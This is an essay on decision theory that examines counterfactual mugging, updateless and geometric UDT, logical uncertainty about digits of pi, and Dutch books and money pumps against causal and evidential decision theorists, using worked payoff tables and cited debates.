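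Demski therefore wants agents to be able to revise their view of which prior is right, even when they haven't thought of anything new. He gives the example of people building an AI system to make decisions using their own prior. They have narrowed the options to two priors but can't tell which is theirs, though the AI will be able to. If the AI is updateless about the answer, it will compromise between the two forever, and the result might be catastrophic according to the correct prior. So the builders want it to find out which prior is theirs and update on the answer. Demski argues that we are in a similar position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

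That gives an agent a reason to drop the lizards if, on reflection, it decides that they never deserved a probability of one in a million. It gives much less reason to stop paying Omega, because 100 weeks of demands are no evidence that one half was the wrong prior for a fair coin. Demski says that some condition must separate what an agent should update on from what it shouldn't, but he doesn't claim to have found it.

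### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski also discusses an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent could treat its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation instead of maximising the average over all of them. A trade that is acceptable once might then become unacceptable if one side kept losing.

In a toy case, Omega will come five times, always with the same coin, and the agent starts with $500. The agent chooses how often to pay by maximising the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails. This is the Nash bargaining solution if the agent would have nothing in either branch without an agreement.

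| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. By the prior this is worth $9,900, against $24,750 for paying all five times.

But the result depends on what happens if the branches don't agree. If the fallback is that the agent refuses on tails and keeps its $500, every payment makes the tails branch worse off, and there is nothing to negotiate. Demski acknowledges that the losing branch gains nothing from an ordinary mugging, so he imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain.

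He made the proposal more precise in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The fallback, π₀, is now the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Πᵢ ( Eᵢ[U | π] − Eᵢ[U | π₀] ),

where Eᵢ is the expected utility if hypothesis i is true. The big Π means that the gains of all the hypotheses are multiplied together. Each hypothesis should get at least as much as it would if the agent updated. (One reader noticed that two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude policies that make hypotheses worse off than the fallback.)

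In Demski's main example, an AI's builders think human values are equally likely to favour puppies or rainbows, and the AI will find out which within seconds. Filling a world with rainbows scores 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies scores 90 if they value puppies. If the values under each hypothesis apply only to the world where that hypothesis is true, a UDT agent makes whatever people turn out to value, for an average score of 95. But suppose those values apply equally to what the AI would have done in the other world. Making what people value still averages 95, while always making rainbows averages 100. The UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even when it knows people want puppies.

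Geometric UDT rules out always making rainbows, because that would produce nothing of value under the puppy hypothesis. A reader thought it was the right answer if people care about both worlds under either hypothesis, since rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed that it would be right if the even odds described what people want. But he thought it would be wrong if people have true values they haven't yet identified, because they would risk getting nothing they value.

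Under the same guarantee, the lizards can no longer get the agent to burn $100 on Earth unless the Earth hypothesis receives something in return. But the guarantee also protects the lizards. They reward updateful behavior, which is how the agent behaves under the fallback, so they would lose if it started paying Omega. If there is nothing else to trade, the agent refuses to pay and Earth gets none of the $4,950.

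The outcome also depends on how the agent divides its prior. If "Earth with heads" and "Earth with tails" are separate hypotheses, the second can veto every payment even without lizards. If they form a single hypothesis about a fair coin, and there are no lizards, the agent pays Omega every week forever. Demski suggests giving more weight to likelier hypotheses, which makes the division matter less but doesn't remove either veto.

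He also concedes that if whatever helps under one hypothesis hurts under another, no policy can beat the fallback under both, and the product can't rise above zero. The agent is then indifferent between the fallback and a policy that does better under every other hypothesis and no worse under these two. Broad priors are likely to contain such pairs. Opposite worlds might protect a UDT agent from the lizards by cancelling them out, but they stop this kind of bargaining from working.

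### No rule for every prior

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no decision theory can eliminate the underlying trade-off. An agent that lets its acts depend on information can respond well to the facts, but anyone who predicts its response may take advantage of it. In Chicken, a driver who swerves whenever the other drives on will never crash, but others can make him swerve by driving on. A driver who drives on regardless will beat cautious opponents and crash into stubborn ones. If both drivers commit early to driving on because they fear that further thought would weaken their position, they crash, which is the worst result for both.

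One reply is that the agent should learn everything and then decide what to use. Soto answers that if this decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the agent through that decision instead. If it doesn't, the agent has in effect chosen by its prior. Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, since they can react to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the difficulty is working out what the earlier self should want. That self has to choose in advance which facts its later acts will depend on, using only what it believes at the time.

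Omega's coin shows why no rule can work for every set of beliefs. If Omega is the only predictor, an agent that lets its payment depend on the coin having landed tails loses $4,950 on average. But if the prior gives enough weight to lizards that reward updating, an agent that ignores the coin does worse. Soto allows that agents might discover kinds of information that are usually safe to use, and that this could solve most of the problem in practice. However, he sees no good reason to expect different agents to settle on the same kinds, and two drivers who each chose carefully by their own prior could still crash.

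## A digit of pi in place of the coin

Demski's suggestion that Omega might use a digit of pi goes back to Nesov, who described such a game in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega says it has just worked out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks for $100. The stakes and rules are the same as with the coin, except that an even digit replaces tails and an odd digit replaces heads.

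To an agent that hasn't calculated the digit, even and odd look equally likely, so the policy of paying is still worth $4,950. But most people feel that a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, whereas the 10,000th digit of pi could no more have been odd than 2 + 2 could have been 5. The reward now depends on something impossible, rather than on something that merely didn't happen. Nesov wanted to get rid of the intuition that this difference matters.

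### Uncertainty about mathematics

*Logical uncertainty* is doubt about what follows from things one already knows. *Embedded Agency* introduces a video game player, Alexei, who can hold a whole game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of button presses would do in any given game. Real agents often don't know this, because working it out takes time.

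Under the usual rules of probability, an agent that is certain of some axioms should be certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of pi. But 50% is still a sensible betting rate for somebody who can't do the calculation. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a forum post about Nesov's game, imagined a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe is ordinary ignorance, and until someone solves the problem, not knowing the answer feels the same.

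Another commenter thought the difference matters for UDT. A UDT agent that sees how a coin landed learns which of the worlds in its prior it is in, but one that calculates a digit learns something about the whole collection of worlds, perhaps that some of them were never possible. The commenter tentatively concluded that the agent shouldn't pay.

The post itself gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI that can't calculate the digit writes a program, P, to play the game for it, and P will have enough computing power to calculate the digit. The AI must decide whether P pays when Omega asks. Making P pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and an AI that considers the two equally likely will accept. P must then pay even though it knows the digit is even as clearly as it knows that 2 + 2 = 4.

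*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a report on a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the resulting conflict. A "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit should pay, and a "smart" one that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But a stupid agent that builds a smart one will build it to pay.

The workshop's solution was to let an agent keep giving weight to theories that its makers couldn't yet rule out. One theory might be ordinary arithmetic plus the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even, and another might be arithmetic plus the claim that it is odd. One of these theories contradicts itself, but it takes a long calculation to find out which. The agent samples random proofs within each theory, favouring short ones, to estimate what each option would lead to.

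An agent like this might seem easy for a bookmaker to exploit, since it could bet on the digit at even odds without calculating it. To prevent this, the workshop had the agent choose which program to run next instead of choosing an act. If the agent can bet $100 on either side, betting without calculating the digit makes nothing on average, while the program "calculate the digit, then bet on the right answer" makes $100 under both theories. In the mugging, the program "calculate the digit and refuse if it is even" makes nothing under either theory, so the agent runs a program that pays the mugger.

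### What the agent would do if the digit were even

When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. This is harder than with the coin. An agent might follow the rule "calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd". The 10,001st digit is 5, so if Omega simply predicted what this agent will do, it would predict payment. The agent would collect $10,000 whenever the digit was odd and pay nothing when it was even, averaging $5,000, which is $50 more than an honest payer makes.

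Nesov's Omega prevents this by altering the agent's code. It finds the step that reports whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer with "even", and runs the rest. The altered agent refuses to pay, so the real agent gets no reward.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega used the parity of 0 instead of the 10,000th digit of pi, and how anyone would compute what the agent would do if 0 were odd. He concluded that the answer is more or less arbitrary and depends on how Omega works. He added that there is an objective answer if Omega asks what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, since Omega can run the agent's unaltered code on that message. Nesov thought the two cases differ only in degree. Little else in an agent's mind depends on the 10,000th digit of pi, so Omega can change it neatly, whereas changing whether 1 is even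 would disturb almost everything.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call logically impossible counterfactuals *counterpossibles* and argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs them. But a false mathematical premise implies everything, so if the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" both have valid proofs. One suggestion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* was that Omega should believe whichever statement has the shorter proof. This works if the agent's behaviour is easier to prove than the digit's parity. If the parity is easier, both proofs can rely on the digit being odd, and Omega then learns nothing about the agent by comparing their lengths.

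### A digit chosen to lose

A reader of Nesov's post objected that Omega could have known the digit beforehand, which would give it a reliable way to extract money. Nesov replied that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. Without that stipulation, an agent that pays is much easier to exploit with the digit than with the coin, because anyone can look up the 10,000th digit of pi, while cheating with a coin requires predicting a toss.

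Suppose a swindler looks up digits of pi in a table and offers the game only when the digit is even. An agent that gives every digit it hasn't calculated a 50% chance of being odd will value the policy of paying at $4,950 and hand over $100 each time. After twenty meetings it is $2,000 poorer. Unlike the impostors who pretend to be Omega, this swindler doesn't have to lie about the digit. He can even sincerely promise to pay if the digit is odd, because he has already checked that it is even.

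This agent is exploited by all four tests. It loses $100 whichever digit the swindler picks, so it has a sure loss, and therefore an expected loss under any prior that accounts for how he picks the digits. It also takes a known loss when it pays, and the swindler profits.

The agent's mistake is that its prior covers the digits but not the way people choose them. About half the digits of pi are even, but all of the swindler's are. Let r be the share of games that swindlers set up, and suppose that in the rest a rule that ignores parity fixes the digit. The policy of paying is then worth

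(1 − r) × $4,950 − r × $100

per game. That is $2,425 if half the games are crooked and $405 if nine in ten are, and it stays positive until r reaches about 98%. A policy-level agent can therefore allow for selection without giving up on paying. But r may not stay put, because swindlers, like impostors, will come more often to an agent that pays.

Telling a swindler from an honest Omega is harder. One participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed rewarding people if the 10¹⁰th digit of pi was 0, 2 or 5. He said he had picked those numbers because we have ten fingers, and had chosen a reward over a punishment by going through the letters of the two words. Another answered that if he could verify that nothing else had influenced the choice, he would treat the event as random with a probability of 0.3, even for the tenth digit. At Nesov's stakes,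 the expected value of paying in such a game would be 0.3 × $10,000 − 0.7 × $100 = $2,930.

That condition is hard to meet. The 10,000th, millionth and billionth digits all seem like innocent choices, and a swindler needs to check only about two such digits to find an even one. A rule about fingers and letters gives him more choices. The same participant suggested a better safeguard, in which Omega tosses a coin to decide whether odd or even digits win. If Omega picks the digit before the toss, knowing the digit gives it no advantage.

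An agent that plays repeatedly, with a new digit each time, can also keep track of the results, as it could with a fresh coin each week. If it stops paying after losing on all of the first ten digits, a swindler can take at most $1,000 from it, and it gives up little if Omega is honest.

### An agent that can tell the digit is false

Some decision theorists doubt that an agent can be updateless about mathematics at all. One argument concerns *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them as they run. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on the claims and the prices serve as probabilities. If a program can detect a pattern that the prices don't reflect, it makes money, and its trades push the prices towards the truth. A *universal inductor* is a version that starts without any theorems and learns only from what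 its user tells it.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why a universal inductor is not a good source of ignorance for an agent that wants to consider a world where a digit of pi is different. A very short program can print the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe. A powerful inductor that has seen many digits therefore puts a high probability on the true later digits. It can be uncertain about which mathematical theory describes its world and still be confident about the result of a calculation.

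Suppose Omega uses a distant binary digit, with a reward of $2 and a cost of $1. If the digit is the winning one, the inductor assigns this a probability near 1, so the agent adopts a policy of paying. It expects never to have to pay, and it gets $2. If the digit is the losing one, the inductor assigns that a probability near 1 too, and the agent refuses. Over both kinds of digit, the agent averages $1, compared with 50 cents for an agent that always pays. Its policy is a more sophisticated form of "pay only if the digit is odd", the rule Nesov's Omega was supposed to defeat.

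Omega could try to defeat it again by altering the agent's calculation. But an inductor's prices come from a vast number of programs. Some calculate pi in ways nobody has invented yet, some do it in encrypted form, and some check their own work for tampering. To corrupt all their results, Omega would have to falsify more and more of mathematics. If it alters only the obvious calculations, the result depends on how the agent calculates. An agent with well-hidden calculations still believes in the winning digit, appears willing to pay, and gets the reward, while one with obvious calculations gets nothing. This game is unfair by the standard that payoffs should depend only on what an agent would do.

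The argument shows that a very powerful agent might get the reward without caring about impossible worlds, but it is weaker against Nesov's problem. One critic objected that if the digit is too distant for anyone to feasibly calculate, the inductor can't predict it either, and that the problem was meant to be about questions the agent can't answer in advance.

### An Omega that is uncertain too

A second reply uses a version of the mugging in which Omega doesn't have to falsify anything. At first, everyone, including Omega, can do only 10⁵ steps of computation, which is too few to learn anything about the parity of the 10¹⁰th digit of pi. During this period, Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit has the losing parity. Later, everyone can do 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which is enough to compute the digit. Omega then asks for the $1 if the parity is the losing one,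 and gives the agent $10 with probability p if it is the winning one.

By the early probabilities, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × p × $10 − 0.5 × $1,

or $4.50 if Omega is sure that the agent will pay. An agent that Omega correctly expects to refuse gets nothing. Paying is the better policy as long as it raises Omega's estimate by more than ten percentage points.

Omega's forecast is ordinary here. Omega predicts what the agent will do if a digit that neither of them knows turns out a certain way, as one might predict what a friend will do if it rains, so it doesn't have to consider impossible worlds. If Omega settles on the game before it learns the digit, it also can't exploit the agent by choosing a losing one. But once the agent computes a losing digit, it is in the same position as Nesov's payer after tails, and a refuser will make the same arguments about the dollar.

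A commenter on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) suggested something similar for the card game between Alice and Bob. A random number generator that neither can predict deals Alice's card, so whether it is high or low is a mathematical fact. She still loses less on average by hiding both high and low cards, and nobody has to ask what would follow if arithmetic were different.

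### Which information to ignore

In these cases, an agent that chooses by policy must still decide how much of its later knowledge should affect whether it pays. The main positions give different answers for a coin, a distant digit of pi and a trivial arithmetic sum.

| What the agent ignores when deciding whether to pay | Coin | Distant digit, once calculated | Whether 2 + 2 is even |
|---|---|---|---|
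| Everything it learns | Pays | Pays | Pays if its prior left this open |
| Everything after an early stage of thinking | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Observations, but not calculations | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Nothing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

An agent of the first kind needs a prior over mathematics that it formed before it knew any, and must follow that prior forever. It would accept bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. An agent of the last kind is updateful. No choice of digit can trick it into paying, but it also gives up the $4,950 in Nesov's original game.

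Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) takes the second position. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time, then uses those early beliefs to pick a policy that can draw on the inductor's later conclusions. It pays if the digit was too hard to compute in the early stage and refuses if it was easy. With a shorter early stage, the agent pays in more muggings but chooses its policy using cruder beliefs. Demski called the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on how long the early stage should last. One reader proposed adding intermediate stages, but this doesn't remove the trade-off, since the agent still chooses the first step using its crudest beliefs.

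A commenter on Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) favored the third position. The commenter argued that an agent that accepts its own calculations never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and can still cooperate in the situations like Newcomb's problem that are common in real life. It does badly in muggings over digits of pi, but those should be rare. Another reason to treat calculations differently is that an earlier self can write down in advance what to do after heads and after tails, but not what to do after every mathematical discovery a later self may make. It would therefore have to hand control to a more powerful reasoner that it doesn't understand.

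The claim about clear thinking is too strong. Such an agent pays if Omega tells it that the 10,000th digit is even, because it has observed a message, but refuses if it then calculates the digit itself. It can foresee this before checking and would rather not check, much as an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem.

Soto first objected that no sharp line separates observations from calculations, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that truths of meaning and truths of fact form two distinct kinds. The commenter answered that we can define the line for any particular agent by counting whatever comes through its senses as observation and whatever it computes internally as calculation. That is enough to build an agent, but the line then depends on how we build it. The same digit is an observation if the agent reads it off a pocket calculator and a calculation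 if it comes from a chip in the agent's head. Nesov's coin raises the same problem, because an agent that knows the laws of physics and the exact state of the world before a deterministic toss could have calculated that the coin would land tails.

The doubts about universal inductors suggest a different approach. Suppose one bit matches another 75% of the time, and Omega plays for the second bit with a reward of $2 and a payment of $1. An agent that always pays averages 50 cents. An agent that looks at the first bit and pays only when it favours a reward averages 62.5 cents. Looking helps as long as the first bit stays the same in the case Omega imagines. In general, the agent should update on whatever stays the same in Omega's imagined case and choose a policy for the rest. The agent doesn't need to classify anything as mathematical or empirical, but it has to know how Omega constructs the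 imagined case, and Dai called that construction arbitrary for a digit of pi.

Soto's other objection was that muggings over mathematics may be less rare than they seem, because bargaining can have the same structure. The MIRI workshop's problem was based on an example of this by Wei Dai. In his example, a digit of pi determines which of two agents controls the universe, one that wants paperclips or one that wants staples. The winner can make 10¹⁰ of what it wants, or hand control to the loser, who could make 10²⁰ of what it wants. Before they know the digit, both can expect to get far more by agreeing that the winner will hand over control. If the winner calculates the digit before agreeing and takes the result as given, it keeps control.

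The commenter replied that an agent that accepts its calculations could recover some of these losses by committing itself in advance, for example by building another agent. But it has to commit before it has thought much, and Soto worried that such an early commitment might be a bad one.

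## Taking money from the agent who refuses

An agent that refuses to pay Omega can also be accused of being exploitable. It can still win the $10,000 if it commits before the toss to paying, but it may have to buy that commitment from somebody, which a payer never has to do. And if the refuser follows causal decision theory, a seller who can predict its choices only slightly better than chance can sell it boxes at a profit.

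### A contract to pay

Suppose an agent that would refuse to pay hears of Omega's game an hour before the toss and can't commit itself to paying without help. A lawyer offers it a contract with a $1,000 penalty for refusing Omega on tails, so Omega will predict that the agent pays. The contract raises the agent's expected winnings from $0 to $4,950, so it will buy the contract at any price below $4,950. An evidential decision theorist will buy at any time before it sees how the coin landed, while a causal decision theorist will buy only before Omega makes its prediction.

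At a price of $4,900, the results are as follows.

| Agent | Heads | Tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays Omega without a contract | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Buys the contract | +$5,100 | −$5,000 | +$50 |
| Refuses without a contract | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The buyer treats Omega exactly as the payer does but ends up with $4,900 less, whichever way the coin lands. Buying the contract is still better than refusing without one, by $50 on average. The lawyer can take nearly all of the gain only because he has no competitors. If there were several lawyers, the price would fall towards the cost of the paperwork, and an agent that can rewrite itself cheaply doesn't need a lawyer.

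After the toss, the lawyer can try to sell the agent a release from the contract. On tails, the agent would pay up to $100 for it. If he charges $99, the agent has spent $4,999 in total and is as unbound as when it started. On heads, a reliable Omega foresees that the agent would have bought the release on tails and refused to pay, so the agent gets no reward and has lost the $4,900. This is a true money pump because the agent loses money whichever way the coin lands.

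But it works only on an agent that doesn't foresee the second sale. An agent that knows the lawyer sells releases will pay nothing for his contract, or will insist on one that he can't cancel. It will still pay $4,900 for that one, because it foresees that it would otherwise refuse to pay the mugger.

### What the buyer can say

An agent who refuses to pay after tails would still have wanted, before the toss, to be bound to pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that CDT agents change their minds similarly in Newcomb's problem. They would pay to commit to one box before the predictor examines them, but without that commitment they would later take both. Most decision theorists don't count this against CDT, because only the early commitment affects what is in the opaque box. EDT agents do much the same in the transparent version,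 changing their minds when they see the money, as refusers in the mugging do when they learn that the coin landed tails.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz gives a more general defence, arguing that an agent controls only what it does now and should treat its future acts like those of another agent. Nobody chooses all the steps of a plan at once, even if the plan may look best to someone who imagines controlling every step. On this view, the refuser buys the contract to protect itself against its own future act, as it might against someone else's.

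I think this defence shows that buying the contract is not a mistake for an agent that would otherwise refuse. It doesn't show that refusing is right, and the refuser still has to pay for the contract, an expense that an agent who pays the mugger avoids. Nesov's agent avoids it too, but only because it learns of the game too late for anyone to sell it a contract.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) only misses a chance to get rich in Newcomb's problem, though critics have long complained that it ends up poor. If it expects the opaque box to be empty, it won't pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case where such an agent gives up money it could have kept by walking away.

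In their Adversarial Offer, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes, or neither, for $1 each. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, so both are full if she predicted that he would buy nothing. Buyer and seller agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time. A box that he buys therefore contains money only a quarter of the time, and on each sale the seller makes an average of

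$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

A CDT buyer reckons differently, because his choice can't change what she did yesterday. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities, before he takes his own choice into account, that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box holds money unless she predicted he would buy it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. The second box's chance is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

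(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

so at least one box has a chance of one half or more. By his reckoning that box is worth at least $1.50, and he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. Once he has paid, he treats the purchase as evidence of what she predicted, and agrees with her that the box is worth 75 cents.

An EDT buyer considers that evidence beforehand and declines. An FDT buyer also declines, because it treats her prediction as depending on its decision.

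The seller can be a much worse predictor than Omega. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least a cent, but the seller makes about a cent per sale on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare her to a good player of rock-paper-scissors, and mention an online program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Unlike Omega, she also has a motive to make her offer.

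### Twenty cents on Monday

The buyer might find $3 in his box, so his loss is certain only if the seller is infallible. Oesterheld and Conitzer guarantee a loss by adding an earlier offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows all the rules, but he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

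A CDT buyer could refuse both offers and lose nothing, but on Monday he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He treats that purchase like any other future event and values it as an onlooker would, at a loss of 25 cents. He therefore pays 20 cents to prevent it. Because he loses that money for certain, the two offers together form a Dutch book.

Foresight makes things worse for him, because he accepts Monday's offer on the basis of what he expects to do on Tuesday. He would accept it even if he followed EDT on Monday, provided that he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. If the seller had instead offered to undo the purchase for a small fee after he bought a box, he could have foreseen this and not bought one.

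The seller doesn't need to know anything the buyer doesn't, because an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to her closed. This answers the objection that anyone can lose bets to a better-informed bookmaker.

The refuser's defence of the lawyer's contract fits this case less well. The refuser sees how the coin landed between signing the contract and meeting Omega, but the buyer learns nothing relevant between Monday and Tuesday, and the seller has made her prediction before either day. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the buyer disagrees with himself only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one. Schwarz accepts that difference because he thinks the buyer never controls both days' choices at once.

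Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, defends CDT agents that pay avoidable fees in a related game with three boxes. He compares such an agent's successive selves, who can't bind one another, to members of a community who ruin their common land through a series of individually rational acts. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, doubts the comparison because such tragedies need people with competing interests, and these selves all want the same total winnings.

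### Beliefs that shift during deliberation

Schwarz's main reply to Oesterheld and Conitzer is that the buyer should revise his initial beliefs before acting. As he leans towards the first box, he should think it more likely that the seller foresaw this and left it empty, so the second box looks better. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) describes the general process, in which the agent works out which option looks best, becomes more confident of taking it, adjusts its other beliefs to match, and repeats this until nothing changes. With two similar boxes, the buyer ends up equally inclined to take either.

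Schwarz holds that a rational choice must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choosing. None of the buyer's options meets this condition, because deciding on one box makes the other look better, and deciding to buy nothing suggests that both boxes are full. So the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how the buyer's indecision will end, the box the buyer finally takes has an even chance of holding $3. The buyer then gains 50 cents on average, which is better than an EDT agent does by buying nothing, and has no reason to pay on Monday.

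That gain comes from being unpredictable. A buyer who always settles ties alphabetically still loses 25 cents on average to a seller who knows his habit, however long he deliberates. Tossing a coin would help, but a seller who can see him toss it could empty the boxes whenever he does. A CDT buyer would then not toss the coin. Schwarz agrees that no choice is stable if the seller can foresee how indecision ends. He finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, though he can understand the view that rationality then gives no guidance. On that view, someone who expected to buy a box anyway should pay the 20 cents, and Schwarz isn't sure how bad that would be.

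*Frustration and Delay* describes a loss that deliberation doesn't prevent. One of two boxes contains $1 million. The agent can take either box now, or take $1,000 now and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already indicated which box the agent will eventually take, and the million is in the other one. Taking the $1,000 doesn't change what is in the boxes or which one the agent will choose.

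CDT still turns the $1,000 down. If the scan is right 99% of the time, the agent values waiting at $11,000, which is the $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million, because it predicts its later choice as an onlooker would. It refuses because at least one box seems worth $500,000 if taken now. An agent that deliberates until its beliefs settle ends up undecided between the two boxes but certain that it won't take the $1,000. The agent refuses whenever the scan's accuracy is above 50.1%. Nobody profits from the refusal, but the agent loses $1,000 and gets nothing in return.

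### Repairing causal decision theory

A buyer who dislikes risk may escape the seller. Solomon shows that a risk-averse form of CDT can prefer a certain $40 to a box that ordinary CDT values at $50 or more. In one version, the agent squares its probability of getting the better result. If it gives a box an even chance of holding $3, it values the purchase at

−$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25

and declines. But as it grows surer that it will decline, it should also grow surer that both boxes are full, and it will buy once it puts a box's chance above about 58%. A more accurate seller can also raise the prize. At 90% accuracy, she can put $9 in the boxes and still make 10 cents per sale, and this buyer will want one even at even odds.

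In another repair, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, the agent follows on Tuesday the policy it would have bound itself to on Monday. This agent keeps its 20 cents, because refusing both offers is better than paying, but it still buys a box in the original one-day sale. In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) proposes a version of CDT that similarly removes the difference between how an agent values present and future acts.

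Any such theory has to specify when the planning starts. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has its brain scanned on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If it follows the plan it would have made before its first decision, it takes one box. Without the peppermint choice, its first decision would come after the scan, and it might take both. The starting point also matters in the mugging, because an agent that follows the plan it would have made before Omega's toss and prediction will pay on tails. This repair can therefore make an agent pay when it would otherwise have refused.

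An agent that wants to keep refusing could use several probability distributions instead of a single one, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. For each box, at least one distribution makes it likely that the box is empty, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuses Omega after tails, because paying at that point costs $100 under every distribution.

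### Which refusers lose money

Evidential decision theorists refuse Omega and also turn down both of the seller's offers, so her profits are evidence against ordinary CDT, not against refusing in general. EDT agents lose money in other ways. They will buy the lawyer's contract, and Gallow describes one that pays to remain ignorant. It must choose between two boxes on behalf of an orphan called Oliver, who can see inside them. The second box always holds $10 more than the first, but a predictor who is right 90% of the time has put an extra $100 in each if he predicted that the agent would take the first. The agent expects $90 if it takes the first box and $20 if it takes the second, so it will take the first if Oliver says nothing. If he tells it what he sees, it will take the second, because that box holds $10 more whatever he sees. It will therefore give up $60 of Oliver's money to keep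 him quiet.

Conitzer had earlier constructed a Dutch book against EDT in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017). Its victim loses her memory between awakenings, and the bookmaker needs to know no more than she does. She takes the losing bets even if she fully understands his scheme. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) gives another case with successive choices where EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and remarks that almost any two theories will each do better in some cases. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions behind the charges of inconsistency over time support a similar charge against every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

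The lawyer can take money only from a client who hears of Omega in advance, and the seller needs at least some ability to predict her customers. If these conditions don't hold, refusers lose nothing to either of them, just as payers lose nothing if they never meet Omega. The losses of refusers and payers compare as follows on the four tests.

| Choice | Compared with | Sure loss | Expected loss by the prior | Known loss | Profiting opponent |
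|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | Refusing | No | No | $100 on tails | No |
| Buy the contract for $4,900 | Refusing without it | No | No | No | No |
| Buy the contract for $4,900 | Paying without it | $4,900 | $4,900 | No | Lawyer |
| Buy a box for $1 | Declining | No | 25 cents | No | Seller |
| Pay 20 cents on Monday | Declining both offers | 20 cents | 20 cents | No | Seller |

A CDT buyer would dispute the expected loss of 25 cents on Tuesday, but he accepts it on Monday and again after buying the box. Paying the 20 cents on Monday isn't a known loss, because if he keeps the money he expects to buy a box, which might contain $3. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying Omega, but it doesn't forbid paying the seller, because the buyer isn't certain what would happen if he turned her down.
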